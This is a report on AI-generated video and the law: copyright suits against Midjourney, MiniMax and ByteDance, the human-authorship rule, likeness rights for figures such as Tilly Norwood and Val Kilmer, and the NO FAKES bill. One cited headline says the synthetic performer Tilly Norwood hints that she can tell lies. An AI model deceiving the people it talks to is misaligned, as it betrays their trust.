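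Japan is the most permissive of the three. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act allows people to use a work for data analysis and other purposes that do not involve enjoying what it expresses, unless this would unreasonably harm the owner. The article can cover commercial training, but official guidance from 2024 excludes training that aims to reproduce the creative expression of particular works. A developer that deliberately taught a model to imitate one anime series therefore could not rely on it. Output that copies a character can infringe in all three places, regardless of the rule on training.

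### Midjourney and MiniMax

Disney and Universal sued the image and video developer Midjourney on 11 June 2025, in the first case by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company. *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) quotes a prompt from the complaint, "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie", which the studios say produced the *Star Wars* character. Warner Bros. Discovery filed a similar suit that September over characters including Superman, Bugs Bunny and Scooby-Doo, and the court merged the two cases in November.

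The studios want damages and a court order halting Midjourney's image and video services until it has proper copyright protections, according to Naraghi in *Major Studios Strike Back*. The halt may be the greater threat, because American law allows up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes, however many clips it made from that work. For 150 works the maximum would be $22.5 million, while the studios put Midjourney's 2024 revenue at $300 million. But the training claim could cover far more works than the characters named in the complaint, which would raise the maximum.

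PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that an order of 29 September 2026 requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a copy of all the images and videos it used to train its video model and five versions of its image model. A named person must swear that the copy is complete. Midjourney's main defence is fair use, so the studios need to know what it copied as well as what its models produce.

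Midjourney has tried to use the studios' own behaviour against them by demanding that they reveal how they use AI internally (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). The court allowed only limited questions, tied to market harm, technical safeguards and the remedies the studios seek (Shumaker, *AI Copyright Showdown*).

Midjourney also wants to remove the claim that it contributed to its users' infringement. In March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed this kind of liability in a case about the internet provider Cox. Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) reports Midjourney's argument that nothing shows it encouraged users to make copyrighted characters. The studios reply, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, that companies remain liable for intentionally promoting infringement. As of mid-October,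 the judge had not decided. Even if Midjourney wins this point, the studios can still argue that it infringes directly when its own computers produce a character.

The same three studio groups have made more progress against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo, which they sued in September 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains how the studios defeated an attempt to have the case dismissed. Two companies behind MiniMax argued that the American court had no jurisdiction over them, but their application for a US trademark was enough to establish it at this stage. They also questioned whether the studios owned the characters separately from the films, but the judge found dozens of the characters distinctive enough for their own copyright protection.

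MiniMax's advertising hurt its case. It had marketed Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and used the studios' superheroes in its adverts. According to the law firm Offit Kurman, MiniMax also sponsored tutorials on making clips such as Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park. Midjourney denies giving this kind of encouragement. On 22 May 2026, the judge let the training claim and the output claim go forward, ruling that the studios' allegations would amount to infringement if proved. He did not decide whether either claim was true or whether fair use would excuse the training.

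### Sora and Seedance

OpenAI's Sora 2 provoked a dispute over whether OpenAI or copyright owners should have to prevent infringement. Shortly before its release on 30 September 2025, the press reported that studios would have to opt out to keep their characters from appearing. Users soon filled the app with familiar cartoon characters. On 3 October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners more detailed control, closer to an opt-in, and a share of revenue. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major studios, replied that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility, not the owners'.

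The Content Overseas Distribution Association, a Japanese group of film, anime and game companies, also complained about training. It asked OpenAI to stop using its members' works without permission and argued that under Japanese law a company can't avoid liability for infringement by accepting objections afterwards. Altman's promise did not resolve this complaint, because a filter installed in October can't undo copying that took place before the release.

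ByteDance had a similar dispute over Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. According to PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026), a viral clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt alarmed Hollywood. The clip's maker said it took a two-line prompt. On 16 February ByteDance promised stronger safeguards, but four days later the MPA sent a letter demanding that it stop infringing. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) calls this the association's first such letter to a major AI company. In March two US senators urged ByteDance to shut the model down.

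Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed on 17 August to strengthen safeguards in ByteDance's video and image models, including those it offers through TikTok and the editing app CapCut. ByteDance says its newer versions protect copyright better. The announced terms cover what the models produce, and people whose work may have been used to train them are still in court. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that in October a California judge let video creators proceed with a claim that ByteDance took millions of YouTube videos for training and bypassed at least some of the site's technical protections. Filters that block famous characters can satisfy a studio that mainly wants to protect Spider-Man, but they offer little to a YouTuber who has no such character.

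### Licences and what became of them

Studios have also sold permission to train on their films. In September 2024 Lionsgate agreed to let Runway train a custom model on its library of more than 20,000 films and programmes. A year later TheWrap reported that the project was in difficulty, partly because the library was too small to train a capable video model. Another obstacle was that a studio may own a film without owning all the rights to its actors' faces. A developer may therefore need licences from many studios, or a general model that has already learned from other material.

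Disney's agreement with OpenAI concerned the videos Sora made more than the works it learned from. On 11 December 2025 the companies announced a three-year licence for Sora users to make short videos using more than 200 Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars* characters, but not actors' faces or voices. Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and show some of the videos on Disney+. The deal collapsed when OpenAI announced Sora's closure in March 2026, and Disney did not make the investment. There is little sign that viewers' objections caused the collapse, and Hub's survey had found considerable interest in a tool for making Disney videos.

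### Whether the public minds

In polls, people tend to side with copyright owners. In Deezer's survey, 65 per cent said that AI companies should not be allowed to train on copyrighted material, and 73 per cent thought it unethical to use such material to generate new music without the artist's clear approval. The survey was about music and came from a company that sells it, and people may feel more protective of a singer than of a large studio such as Disney.

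There is much less evidence that objections to unlicensed training change what people watch. In the label experiments, participants learned whether AI had made something, but not whether the developer had paid for its training data, so the results can't separate this objection from a dislike of AI-made work. A fair test would be to show everyone the same generated film, and tell some viewers that the model learned from licensed footage and others that it learned from footage used without permission.

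The limited evidence of how viewers behave suggests the opposite. According to AFP's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026), people watched some of the Seedance clips of film stars and superheroes millions of times. The unlicensed characters were probably much of the attraction. Watching a free clip out of curiosity is weaker evidence of acceptance than paying for a film, but these views show no sign of a boycott. Viewers also have no practical way to check what a model was trained on, and film credits do not list this data.

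### How the disputes affect the use of AI video

Copyright therefore affects adoption mainly through companies and their lawyers. The clearest effect is on what the tools will generate. OpenAI and ByteDance both tightened their controls within days or months of complaints. The Information also reported in March 2026 that ByteDance had postponed Seedance 2.0's worldwide launch because of the disputes. The delay was temporary, and ByteDance released the more capable Seedance 2.5 in July, more than two weeks before signing its agreement with the MPA.

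Filters can also block legitimate work. One strict enough to block descriptions of Captain Marrow that don't name him may also reject another creator's badger character, and a public tool may prevent a studio from generating a character it owns. Professional users therefore have a reason to want private models or special permissions, which cost more than a public subscription.

An unsettled lawsuit over a video tool is a risk to everything a studio or advertiser makes with it, so some developers try to reassure customers. Adobe advertises its Firefly models as commercially safe because they were trained on licensed and public-domain material. It also offers some business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover certain costs if an owner sues over the output. Such promises usually exclude customers who try to copy something. Moonvalley, a smaller company, sells a video model that it says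 it trained only on licensed footage. The word "licensed" can still give too favourable a picture of the training data. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5 per cent of the images used to train an early Firefly model were AI-generated, including some made with Midjourney.

Cautious companies may use these products when they would otherwise avoid AI video, so copyright can shift spending towards some developers without reducing the total. Copyright favours developers who can afford licences and legal costs, and owners with large catalogues to sell.

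Disney has sued Midjourney and MiniMax, but it has also licensed its characters to OpenAI. It announced that licence the day after it sent Google a cease-and-desist letter. Suing a company that uses characters without paying is consistent with licensing them to one that pays, although Midjourney treats the studios' own use of AI as relevant to its defence. The licences may even help the lawsuits, because if judges count lost fees as harm, each deal is evidence of a market that unlicensed developers have damaged.

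## Who owns an AI-generated film

A producer who generates a film with AI may not own all of it. In the United States and most other countries, copyright requires a human author, so if a model determined what appears in a shot, anyone may be free to copy that shot, sell it or use it in an advert. A studio also can't license a character, or sue over one, unless it owns the character. These limits could deter a producer even if no viewer or actor objected to AI.

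### Thaler and the human-authorship rule

In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", with the US Copyright Office. According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*, he described it as "Created autonomously by machine" and named his system, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author. The Office refused, and in 2025 a federal appeal court agreed that copyright requires a human author. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

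The Supreme Court's refusal to hear Thaler's case leaves the appeal ruling in place, but the Court could still consider the question in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026). Thaler's case also does little to settle who owns most AI video, because he claimed no human contribution. Filmmakers usually write prompts, choose among the results and edit them, so they need to know how much of this work makes them authors.

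### Why prompts alone are not enough

In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (January 2025), the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that using AI to assist human creativity does not affect copyright, but that with current technology, prompts alone do not give users enough control to count as authors.

Copyright covers the way someone expresses an idea, and the US Copyright Office considers a prompt closer to an idea. It compared prompting to commissioning a sculpture, where even detailed instructions do not make the customer an author. As an example, it asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, and specified the weather, lighting and focus. Gemini supplied the cat's breed, pose and expression, added a human hand holding the newspaper, and later produced a very different cat from the same prompt.

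Some people told the US Copyright Office that revising a prompt until the picture looks right is like dabbing paint on a canvas. The Office replied that each revision "re-rolls" the dice, and that the user ends up accepting the system's interpretation. Audiences may give a filmmaker credit for months of prompting, but the time spent makes no difference to the Office because American copyright protects originality, not hard work.

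Others pointed out that Jackson Pollock didn't control exactly where his paint landed. The Office answered that he chose the colours and layers and applied them with his own body. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that a person should count as the author if a detailed prompt makes the output reflect their original conception. The Office accepted that better tools might change its conclusion, so this argument may grow stronger as video models follow instructions more closely.

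Filmmakers can already gain protection in other ways. If a director uploads a drawing and it remains recognisable in the generated shot, copyright still covers the drawing. *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (Sookman, 2025) quotes two further routes from the Office's report: a person can arrange AI material creatively enough to make the whole an original work, or modify it enough to make the changes original. Someone who cuts many clips into a sequence can therefore be the author of that sequence, although merely choosing one clip from many does not make them the author of the clip. The makers of the Kalshi advert, who cut it together from generated clips, probably have copyright in the edit but not in the individual clips.

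### Allen's 624 rounds of prompts

Jason Allen is challenging the Copyright Office's view of prompts in a federal court in Colorado. He made the picture "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" with Midjourney over 624 prompting sessions, according to The TMCA's *Testing the Limits of Copyright Protection for A.I.-Generated Art*, then edited it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. He says in his August 2025 motion that the picture "literally won a state art competition", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025).

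Allen compares Midjourney to a camera. In 1884 the Supreme Court rejected an argument that photographs are the product of a machine and so have no human author, noting that the photographer had posed the sitter and chosen the costume and draperies. Allen can say that he made similar choices in words. The Office answers that a photographer's choices determine what the camera records, whereas Midjourney determined how Allen's words became a picture.

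The case may not settle this disagreement. In its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office argues that Allen could probably have registered his own changes if he had disclaimed the Midjourney image, as it asked him to. The Office says it has registered thousands of works created using AI. Because Allen insisted on claiming the whole picture, the judge could uphold the refusal without deciding whether other prompts would be enough for copyright. The latest entry in Law360's case tracker, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, is dated 20 January 2026 and covers the Office's brief, not a ruling.

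Disclaimers have a drawback for filmmakers. Applicants must disclose more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material, so competitors can learn from the public register that parts of a film are free to copy. Hiding the use of AI is risky, because American owners generally have to register a work before they can sue, and a defendant can then question how the film was made.

### China, Britain and Italy

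Some Chinese courts have been more willing to protect AI-generated images. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a case in which Li Yunkai generated an image and Liu Yuanchun shared it online without permission. The court ruled for Li because his prompts had determined certain details of the image. In another case, a creator edited a generated image with software, and the court ordered two businesses that had used it to pay compensation. Only the first case clearly conflicts with the Office's position, because the Office might also protect the edits in the second. Both cases concerned still images, and Chinese courts have not always protected AI output.

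Since 1988, British copyright law has covered computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that have no human author. Protection lasts 50 years, and the law treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for the work as its author. With today's tools, that is usually the person who typed the prompt. But a work must also be original, which British courts now take to mean that it reflects its author's creative choices. It's unclear how a work with no human author could meet that requirement, and the courts have hardly examined the 1988 rule.

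In March 2026 the government proposed to remove the rule, having found little evidence that anyone relied on it. In its online survey, 78 per cent of those who answered the relevant questions opposed keeping the rule, often because they feared that AI content would flood the market. Many respondents came from the creative industries, so the survey is a poor measure of public opinion. It does show how objections to AI can affect producers through the law, even if audiences behave no differently.

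AI-generated video and audio would still have copyright protection after the change. Separate British copyrights cover films and sound recordings whether or not anyone was creative in making them, so a recording of birdsong qualifies just as a recording of a song does. The government does not propose to remove these copyrights.

*Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) describes a dispute over Italian Brainrot, a cast of AI-generated meme creatures such as a shark in trainers. Two creators and a rights-management company asked a court in Genoa to stop other companies from selling trading cards, figures and albums of the characters. On 6 November 2026 the judge refused. Italian law protects works made with AI tools if they result from the author's own intellectual work. The claimants' main evidence was a reconstructed ChatGPT session of about 15 minutes, with six prompts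 behind the lead character, and the judge did not accept it as a sign of authorship. The products remain on sale, but the decision is provisional and the claimants can still argue unfair competition at a full trial.

### A ten-minute film in three countries

Suppose a director writes a script about the last night of a car ferry. She generates several hundred clips from text prompts, keeps 90 and edits them into a ten-minute film. A synthetic voice not modeled on any real person reads her narration. The table shows whether copyright is likely to cover each part. The answers for China are the least certain because they are based on rulings about still images, not film.

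| Part of the film | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script, including the words of the narration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each generated shot | No | Possibly, if her prompts determined enough detail | Yes, as a film recording |
| Choice, order and timing of the shots | Yes, if creative enough | Probably | Yes, as part of the film recording |
| Sound of the synthetic voice | No | Unsettled | Yes, as a sound recording |

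In the United States, a competitor could not sell copies of the whole film, because that would copy the script and the edit. But it could use the shot of the ferry leaving harbour, without the narration, in a holiday advert. It could even reuse all 90 shots in a film with a different story and new words, but if the new film kept her plot and characters, it might infringe the copyright in her script.

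In Britain, the competitor could not copy the ferry shot, but it could generate its own shot of a ferry leaving a similar harbour in the same light, because film copyright covers the recording and not the look of what it shows. In China, a competitor that copied the shot would risk a court accepting the director's prompts as creative choices.

The countries differ more if the model also writes the script and edits the film. The video that GPT-6 Astra made from Nate Herk's single instruction comes close to this. In the United States, such a film would probably have no copyright, and anyone could upload or sell it. In Britain, the proposed change would end any protection the script has under the 1988 rule, but film copyright would still prevent direct copying. Each country applies its own law, so British copyright would not prevent copying in America.

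### What distributors, insurers and Netflix want

Distributors pay for exclusive rights to a film, so they usually ask for its chain of title. These documents show that the producer acquired the rights from the writer, the composer and everyone else who contributed. A generated shot that has no author has no copyright for the producer to acquire. AI companies can give up any claim to what their tools produce, and OpenAI told the British government that it claims no copyright in outputs, but this does not give the producer a copyright in such a shot.

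Producers also need to check the terms of the tools they use. In *Cinema, IA e diritto d'autore*, an article on film and copyright law, Vessia (2026) finds overlooked risks in these terms, including possible infringement of the copyright in material that filmmakers put into the tools. Uploading an unreleased script could therefore create a problem with a part of the film that copyright clearly covers.

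Distributors also commonly require errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims such as copyright infringement and defamation. It protects a producer whose film resembles someone else's, but generally doesn't replace income lost when a competitor lawfully copies an unprotected shot. A producer who promises a distributor exclusive rights in every shot may have to pay compensation if the promise proves false. Because these contracts are usually private, nobody knows how many sales have failed for this reason.

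Netflix has published its guidance for production partners, and TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* notes that it also applies to outside vendors. The trade magazine Broadcast lists five principles:

- The output does not copy identifiable features of material the production doesn't own, or infringe copyright.
- The tools do not store, reuse or train on production data.
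- Partners use the tools in a secure business environment where possible.
- Generated material is temporary and does not appear in the finished work.
- Partners do not use AI to replace performances or union-covered work without consent.

Partners who answer "no" or "unsure" to any of Netflix's AI principles must consult the company and may need written approval, according to the text Willison (2025) quotes. The principles therefore make AI easier to use for planning than for finished shots, as does the human-authorship rule. But none of them covers whether Netflix could own the output, and the company may be equally worried about audiences or unions. The principles also do not ban generated footage, since Netflix has shown a generated scene in *The Eternaut*.

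### How much ownership a producer needs

Many producers can manage without copyright in every shot. Pirates mostly want whole films, and a whole film normally includes a script and an edit that copyright covers. Trade marks can stop competitors from selling goods under a film's name or logo, but they generally don't stop anyone from copying footage. An advertiser may lose little if people copy an advert, because copies spread its message and the campaign will soon end. Applicants have registered thousands of AI-assisted works in the United States, which suggests that they find partial protection worth having.

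Few respondents to the British consultation said they used the 1988 rule, which gives this view some support. Only about a third answered a question on how removing the rule would affect their own organisation, but 41 per cent of those expected some harm. Their most common worry was that this would cause confusion, so uncertainty may deter some companies more than losing the right itself.

The obstacle is probably small for AI-assisted films but larger for wholly generated ones, especially in the United States, and for any film whose value lies in its characters. The ferry film's script protects the captain's words and actions, but if a model designed his face and uniform, a toy company might be free to copy them. A licence to make captain dolls is worth little if other companies can make them without one. The Tokyo Ticker advises companies to keep dated records of their work and to have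 people redraw AI-made characters. A studio could also have an artist draw the captain before anyone generates a shot, so that copyright covers the drawing and whatever parts of it remain recognisable on screen.

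## Consent to the use of a face or voice

If a model had given the ferry captain a real actor's face, the director would have had to get the actor's permission as well as redraw the uniform. Permission to use a person's face is separate from copyright.

AI can copy a living person with or without permission, copy a dead person, or generate a synthetic performer using what it has learned from recordings of thousands of people. Suppose a furniture company wants Martin Hale, a popular weather presenter, to recommend its sofas. The table shows who might have a complaint about each way of making the advert with AI.

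| Method | Person copied | Viewers | Other performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hale licenses a digital replica | He may lose control if the contract allows uses he did not foresee | They may think he spoke the words himself | Extras may lose a day's work |
| The company copies Hale without asking | He loses control and receives no fee | They may think he recommends the sofas | A presenter who would have taken the job loses it |
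| Hale has died, and his daughter licenses a replica | He can no longer agree or refuse | They may take the advert for old footage | A living presenter loses the job |
| A model generates an invented presenter | Nobody in particular, but the people whose recordings trained the model may have received nothing | They may think the presenter exists | A human presenter loses the job |

A clear label answers only the viewers' complaint. Hale's permission answers his own, but it does nothing for performers who lose work.

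### Why copyright does not cover a face

Copyright protects works that people create, and Hale's face is not one. A photographer may own a picture of him and a broadcaster may own his forecasts, but a newly generated clip need not copy either. American copyright law also lets anyone make a new recording that imitates the voice in an old one.

Performers often have no copyright in their own filmed performances. In 2012 the actress Cindy Lee Garcia discovered that a producer had taken her performance in what she thought was an adventure film, dubbed over her lines and used it in an anti-Islamic video. She received death threats. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that she had no copyright in her five-second performance, so she could not use copyright to have the video taken down.

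In the United States, people can sometimes rely on a right of publicity, which lets them control the commercial use of their name, face or voice. In the 1980s, the agent of the singer Bette Midler turned down a Ford commercial, and Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A court held in 1988 that a voice can't be copyrighted. But it let Midler sue under California law, because the advertiser had deliberately copied a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell cars.

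In the United States, publicity rights come mostly from state law and are strongest against adverts and merchandise. Filmmakers have more freedom to portray real people because the constitution protects free speech. In much of continental Europe, personality rights rest on dignity and privacy, so people can rely on them even if their faces have no commercial value. Britain has no general right in one's own image. The singer Rihanna stopped the retailer Topshop from selling a T-shirt with her photograph on it, but only because buyers might have thought she had endorsed it.

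All of these rights depend on a recognisable individual, so they offer little protection against a synthetic performer who resembles nobody in particular.

### Tilly Norwood

Tilly Norwood is a synthetic performer in the form of a young actress. The British studio Particle6 presented the character in 2025 after trying about 2,000 versions, according to CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*. The studio's founder, Eline van der Velden, said at an industry event in Zurich that September that talent agents were interested in the character and that she expected to announce its agency within months.

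The claim that agents were interested in the character came from the person with the most to gain from it. Parris, in *How Much AI Will Audiences Accept in Movies and Music?*, calls the reports dubious because no credible agency would alienate its human clients by signing the character. The actress Melissa Barrera said publicly that she hoped actors would drop any agent who signed it, and leaders of two large American agencies, WME and Gersh, said their agencies would not. Agencies depend on commission from actors who can leave, so a few angry clients could block such a deal regardless of what audiences thought.

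Emily Blunt called the character, Norwood, frightening and asked agencies to stop. The American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, said Norwood was not an actor but the product of a program trained on countless performers' work without permission or pay. The Scottish actress Briony Monroe later said the character seemed to have her features and mannerisms. The studio, Particle6, denied using her likeness and said it had designed the character from scratch. The union and the studio could both be right, since a studio can design a new face with a tool trained on actors' films.

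The character has since received more publicity than work. AP (2026) reported a music video in March 2026, and in July Particle6 announced a feature film, *Misaligned*, with Norwood in the lead. At a press conference in September, the character answered questions in French, Italian and German but declined to improvise, according to *Tilly Norwood* (Ζώταλη, 2026). *AI bot Tilly Norwood would love to work with Tom Holland* (The A.V. Club, 2026) reports that Van der Velden then presented it again at the Zurich Film Festival. Fortune interviewed the character in late November for *AI actress Tilly Norwood hints that she can tell lies* (Edwards, 2026). But the character's website still lists *Misaligned* as in development, and Particle6 is producing it, so the film is not evidence that other studios want to hire a synthetic lead.

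Particle6 also now presents the character as "an awareness project" on its website, *Tilly Norwood*, and calls for rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure. In CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*, van der Velden argues that the character generates work for creative people and does not take actors' jobs. *Misaligned* will employ directors, writers, editors and AI specialists. She may well be right about crews, but actors are complaining that none of them will play the leading role.

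### Celebrities in Sora

When OpenAI launched its Sora 2 app on 30 September 2025, it required consent for videos of living people but not of dead people. Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded themselves, chose who could use the resulting replica and could withdraw permission later. OpenAI meant to block videos of living public figures who had not consented, but it allowed "historical figures", and users soon made clips of Martin Luther King Jr., Michael Jackson and Robin Williams. Williams' daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father.

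On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of King after users made disrespectful ones. OpenAI also said that representatives of other recently deceased public figures could ask it to block their likenesses. Families still had to object, so the policy gave little protection to dead people without an organised estate.

The safeguards for living people also failed. Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, appeared in Sora videos without his consent and took the matter to SAG-AFTRA. In a joint statement with Cranston, the union and several talent agencies on 20 October, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its controls.

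A small number of relatives, performers and agents brought about both changes within three weeks of the launch. Public unease had not led to either change, and viewers were not staying away, since the app was at the top of Apple's American download chart in early October.

### Val Kilmer's last role

The director Coerte Voorhees cast Val Kilmer as a priest in the film *As Deep as the Grave* about five years before the actor died in 2025. Kilmer was too ill to shoot any scenes, and in March 2026 the producers announced that an AI-generated version of him would play the part. His estate gave permission and was paid, AP reported. Both his children approved, according to ISPR's *Val Kilmer resurrected by AI in new film* (2026). SAG-AFTRA's guidance requires producers to get consent from an authorised representative or the union if a performer did not give it before death.

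There is good reason to think Kilmer would have agreed. He wanted the part, and after throat cancer damaged his voice, he worked with the company Sonantic on an AI replacement, which he called "an incredibly special gift", according to Mediaite's *Val Kilmer to Be Resurrected with AI for New Film Role*. But agreeing to play a priest is different from agreeing to let software play the role, and Kilmer valued the artificial voice as a way to tell his own story. The film also does more than complete the performance he had agreed to give, because the generated Kilmer looks as he did in the 1990s, ISPR reports, although he was about 60 when Voorhees cast him.

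*Does AI-Resurrection Harm the Dead?* (Burkett, 2026) uses Kilmer's film to ask whether a replica can harm someone who no longer exists. One theory holds that an event is bad for a person if it frustrates their desires, even if they never find out. Burying someone who wanted to be cremated would then harm them, and generating a performance by an actor who had opposed it would harm the actor. On this theory, the film probably does Kilmer no harm.

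Burkett then raises a difficulty. He once wanted to be a lawyer, but his career in philosophy does not harm him, because he no longer has that desire. Some philosophers conclude that thwarting a desire harms a person only if the person still has the desire at the time. If death ends a person's existence, the dead have no desires, so on this view nothing could harm them.

This conclusion is hard to accept, since it would also mean that ignoring people's wills never harms them. A better explanation of Burkett's example is that he changed his mind, which a dead actor cannot do. But even if nobody can harm the dead, a replica can distress a family or mislead an audience.

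In early December 2026 the producers released a three-minute scene, which some viewers called impressive and others soulless, according to Outlaw (2026), in *Full Scene of AI-Generated Val Kilmer Called "Impressive" By Some*. The filmmakers hope for an "*Avatar* moment", but The A.V. Club disparages them in its headline, *Cinematic necromancers say AI Val Kilmer could be "an Avatar moment"* (2026). People who comment on a free clip may not represent those who buy tickets, and there will be no ticket sales to examine until the film is released. The producers expect that to happen in 2027, according to ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026). They had hoped for 2026 but were still looking for a distributor in March, and there is no evidence that objections to AI caused the delay.

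### State laws, the NO FAKES bill and Denmark

California supplemented its publicity law with two statutes that took effect in January 2025. One protects living performers from vague contracts. It makes a clause permitting a digital replica unenforceable if three conditions are all met: the replica would do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person, the contract does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a suitable union agreement. The other statute requires permission, for 70 years after a performer's death, to use a replica of that performer in a film or recording, with exceptions for uses such as satire and documentary.

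Tennessee's ELVIS Act has been in force since July 2024. It protects everyone's voice as well as their name and likeness, and it covers simulated voices. People can also sue the supplier of a tool whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without permission.

The United States has no federal equivalent. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone, famous or not, the right to authorise highly realistic replicas that others can readily identify as them. Living people could license this right for up to ten years at a time but could not sell it outright. A licence would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, unless a union agreement on replicas governed it. After a licence expired, producers could keep using an authorised replica under its terms, so actors who changed their minds could refuse new performances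 but not withdraw old ones.

Heirs would hold the right for ten years after a person's death. They could then renew it every five years, up to a limit of 70 years after the death, by showing that the person's face or voice was still in public use. The amended text makes this easy for film stars' families, because an old film still on sale counts as use. Heirs of people who died more than ten years before the law passed would have 90 days to register once it took effect. King's heirs could therefore gain protection until 2038 at the latest.

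The bill exempts parody, satire and relevant uses in news. It also exempts biographical portrayals, even partly fictional ones, unless they falsely suggest that the person took part. Developers of general video tools would not be liable just because customers could make replicas with them, but sites that host users' videos would have to remove an unauthorised replica after a valid complaint. In the version that senators introduced in May, telling viewers that AI made the replica was no defence, so a company could satisfy a labelling law and still be liable for copying someone's face.

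The current NO FAKES bill is the fourth version in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). It added a way for users to contest removals, after open-internet groups criticised earlier drafts. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026. The vote was unanimous, and Hollywood, record companies and large technology firms supported the bill, according to S&P Global (2026). But on 30 September Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

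Performers therefore still depend on state laws. Senator Blackburn's office says in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* that the bill would override future state laws. The May version made an exception for rights to sue over replicas under state laws in place by 2 January 2025, which would include the California and Tennessee statutes.

Denmark's government proposed a broader right in 2025. Its draft would let anyone object when others share realistic AI imitations of their face or voice without consent, and would protect performers against imitations of their performances. Protection would last until 50 years after death, and parody and satire would be exempt. Although a face has no author, the draft puts these rights in the Copyright Act, as a separate protection alongside copyright. Ordinary people would not need to show that their faces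 had commercial value.

### Whether consent is enough

These laws allow a replica once the right person has agreed to it, but some viewers still object. In DIYPhotography's *A Year After His Death, AI Val Kilmer Will Star*, the writer accepts that the Kilmer film is about as ethical as such a project can be, yet is "terrified" by it. Most of Gallup's respondents rejected AI-made people in adverts even with disclosure, and most of YouGov's objected to re-creating dead actors. Neither result separates replicas made with permission from those made without it, so opposition might be lower when a family has approved.

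Consent also doesn't resolve complaints from people outside the agreement. Voorhees could have given Father Fintan to a living actor, and the Kilmer family's permission does not compensate whoever would have played him. Permission may not mean much if an unknown performer must sign a broad replica clause or lose the part.

A synthetic performer may not correspond to any real person who could give consent. A developer could seek permission from everyone whose recordings trained the model, but each payment would probably be small. If 20,000 performers shared £1 million equally, each would receive £50. That might settle a complaint about uncompensated use, but it would not make up for losing a role. New York's disclosure rule for adverts helps viewers but does not let actors block the use of synthetic performers.

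Consent laws may even encourage producers to use synthetic performers, since an invented face needs no licence. But the distinction between an invented face and a copied one is hard to enforce. A producer could ask for a rugged action star of the 1990s and get a character who resembles a real actor. Under the NO FAKES bill, the producer would be liable only if they knew the character was an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoided finding out. The actor would also have to show that people could readily identify the character as him, which is difficult if they share only a few mannerisms.

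Defenders of synthetic performers reply that audiences already accept invented people. Van der Velden has compared Norwood to animation, puppetry and computer graphics. Audiences have also paid to see computer-generated doubles of dead actors, such as Peter Cushing, who died in 1994 and was digitally recreated for the 2016 *Star Wars* film *Rogue One* with his estate's permission. Some viewers found the likeness unsettling, but the film took more than $1 billion worldwide. Cushing's character had a supporting part in a very popular series, so the film's success is weak evidence of how audiences would receive a generated lead.

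The comparison is less useful for judging lost work, because people still gave the performances. An actor, Guy Henry, played Cushing's part on set before effects artists replaced his face with Cushing's. A synthetic performer that used a paid actor's voice and movements would be much closer to these precedents than one that a model generates entirely, and a union could bargain for that actor.

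## Jobs, pay and credit for creative workers

Consent requirements protect only people whose permission a producer needs. Suppose a studio generates a draft screenplay with a language model and hires a writer to make it filmable. The studio classifies the job as a rewrite, which pays less than an original script, and tells her to keep the model's ending, which she thinks is terrible. She replaces nearly everything else, but the credits list her below the producer who typed the prompt. The studio also doesn't hire a second writer to work with her, as it once would have.

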